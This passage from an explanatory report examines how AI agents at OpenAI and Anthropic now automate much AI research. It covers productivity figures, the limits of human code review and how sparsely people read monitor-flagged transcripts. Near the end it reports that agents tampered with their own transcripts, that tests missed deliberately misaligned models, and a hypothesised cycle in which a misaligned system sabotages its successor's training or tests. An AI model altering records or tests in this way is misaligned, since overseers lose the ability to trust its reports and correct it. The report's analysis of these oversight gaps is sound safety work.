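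| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 in August 2026 | 5.7 by November 2026 | OpenAI; Pistillo and colleagues |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours that agents finish unaided | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 | TechRadar |
| The same for tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 | TechRadar |

Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes it with only high-level human supervision. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the tasks that involved writing software to serve models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

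Figures for staff output also need careful interpretation. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude raised output fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence, most of which comes from patchy, voluntary company releases,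 is insufficient to forecast automated AI research.

Both companies say people still make the decisions that matter most. OpenAI said in September that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra, released that month. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

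### From one part to a whole pipeline

In architecture search, people listed the possible operations, wrote the score and chose the photographs for the final test. Much of today's automation still has this form. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was the share of a gap that a method recovered:

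share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80% accuracy, recovering 23% of the gap would mean 64.6% accuracy and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, much as DARTS and VeLO did worse outside the conditions their developers had used. The precedents are fairly good guides to work of this kind.

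They are weaker guides to agents that change many parts of a system together.

| | Most earlier replacements | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | People listed them | Agents can write any code their tools allow |
| Objective | People wrote it | People usually still set it |
| Extent | One part at a time | Code, data, experiments and evaluations |
| What remains to inspect | Weights, a layout or a formula | Code and logs, as well as the weights of any trained network |
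| Review | People examined the result | Other AI systems examine most of it first |

Replacing one part at a time made faults easier to trace. If an agent makes 20 changes to a training pipeline and one of them harms the model, a developer can find it in at most five tests by repeatedly undoing half of the changes still in question and checking whether the fault remains. If the fault appears only when two particular changes occur together, there are 190 possible pairs, and undoing either half of the changes may remove the fault without showing which pair caused it. Each test may need a training run. OpenAI had this difficulty with the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, where each change looked beneficial alone. Sona and GenPage, which each replaced several models at once, also had side effects that their developers had not fully explained when they published.

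### Readable programs and the volume of code

Agents mostly produce code, which people can read. Google DeepMind presented readability as one of the advantages of FunSearch, its 2023 system. People supply a program with one function missing and a second program that scores the result. A language model writes versions of the function and receives some of the highest-scoring ones as examples for its next attempt. The output is a short program that shows how to construct a solution. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, can change whole files of code.

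One of AlphaEvolve's results helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. For each machine, c is the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use and m the share of its free memory:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A machine where the job would use half of the processor capacity and half of the memory scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine where it would use 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25, so the job goes to the first. An engineer can see within minutes that the formula avoids leaving a machine with plenty of memory and hardly any processor capacity to use it. AlphaEvolve's developers said that Google preferred the formula to a trained network partly because it was easier to interpret and debug. An engineer can't tell from the formula why its four terms should count equally, but can change one and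 run the scorer again. Lion, the optimiser found by program search, was just as easy to criticise and amend.

These are small programs with a clear score. In a whole research codebase, the limit is the reader's time. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need a full eight-hour day to review eight times as much. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. It also says that many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Its definition of good code includes whether another engineer can understand it and build on it, but its measurements cover only whether the code works, and its only evidence on readability is staff opinion. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's admission, in a report, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

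Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective analysis, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had written that code, so the test mostly measured how well Claude finds other people's mistakes, whereas Claude now writes most of the code it reviews. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious mistake and the reviewer misses 30% of such mistakes. Then 3% of changes go in with a mistake if the misses are unrelated to the writer's blind spots, but up to 10% do if the reviewer shares all of those blind spots. Earlier cases show similar shared errors. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o relied on the same kind of ratings that had helped to make the model flattering, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier reproduced the generous scores of the language model that labelled its examples.

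Human checks on the agents' behaviour are even more limited. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's published figures that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about one or two in every thousand. People read around 50 of these, which is one flagged transcript in 2,000 and about 0.0001% of all transcripts or less. The monitors look for harmful behaviour, so the figure does not measure how much code people review. The estimate also comes from an organisation that wants companies to disclose more, though the arithmetic is easy to check.

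### Opaque processes on top of opaque weights

The earlier cases count against Clune's suggestion that an opaque design process might add little to the problem of opaque weights. When somebody foresaw a failure, or could have, the clue was usually in the design. Maguire foresaw one by reading a date rule. The clues to others were in C4's list of blocked words, the examples behind DCLM's filter and the sources of the COVID-19 X-rays, which anyone could have read. Nobody foresaw a failure by reading a network's weights. If people no longer know how an AI system was designed, they lose this way of foreseeing failures, which they still had when only the weights were opaque.

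However, an automated process need not be opaque. Human designers often kept poor records, as in the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed and the architecture searches that Li and Talwalkar checked. Software can automatically log an agent's commands, data sources and failed attempts. A company that kept such logs and had people examine the important choices might know more about its training data than the teams that built the COVID-19 classifiers knew about theirs.

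This works only if the record is accurate. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents attempted to tamper with their own transcripts during the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned (to pursue goals their developers did not intend). They describe a possible "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned system alters the training of its successor or spoils the tests that would have exposed it, and the successor does the same with greater ability. They present the cycle as a risk and do not report an observed case. DARTS picked poor layouts and the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, but neither could alter the evidence that researchers later used to find the fault.
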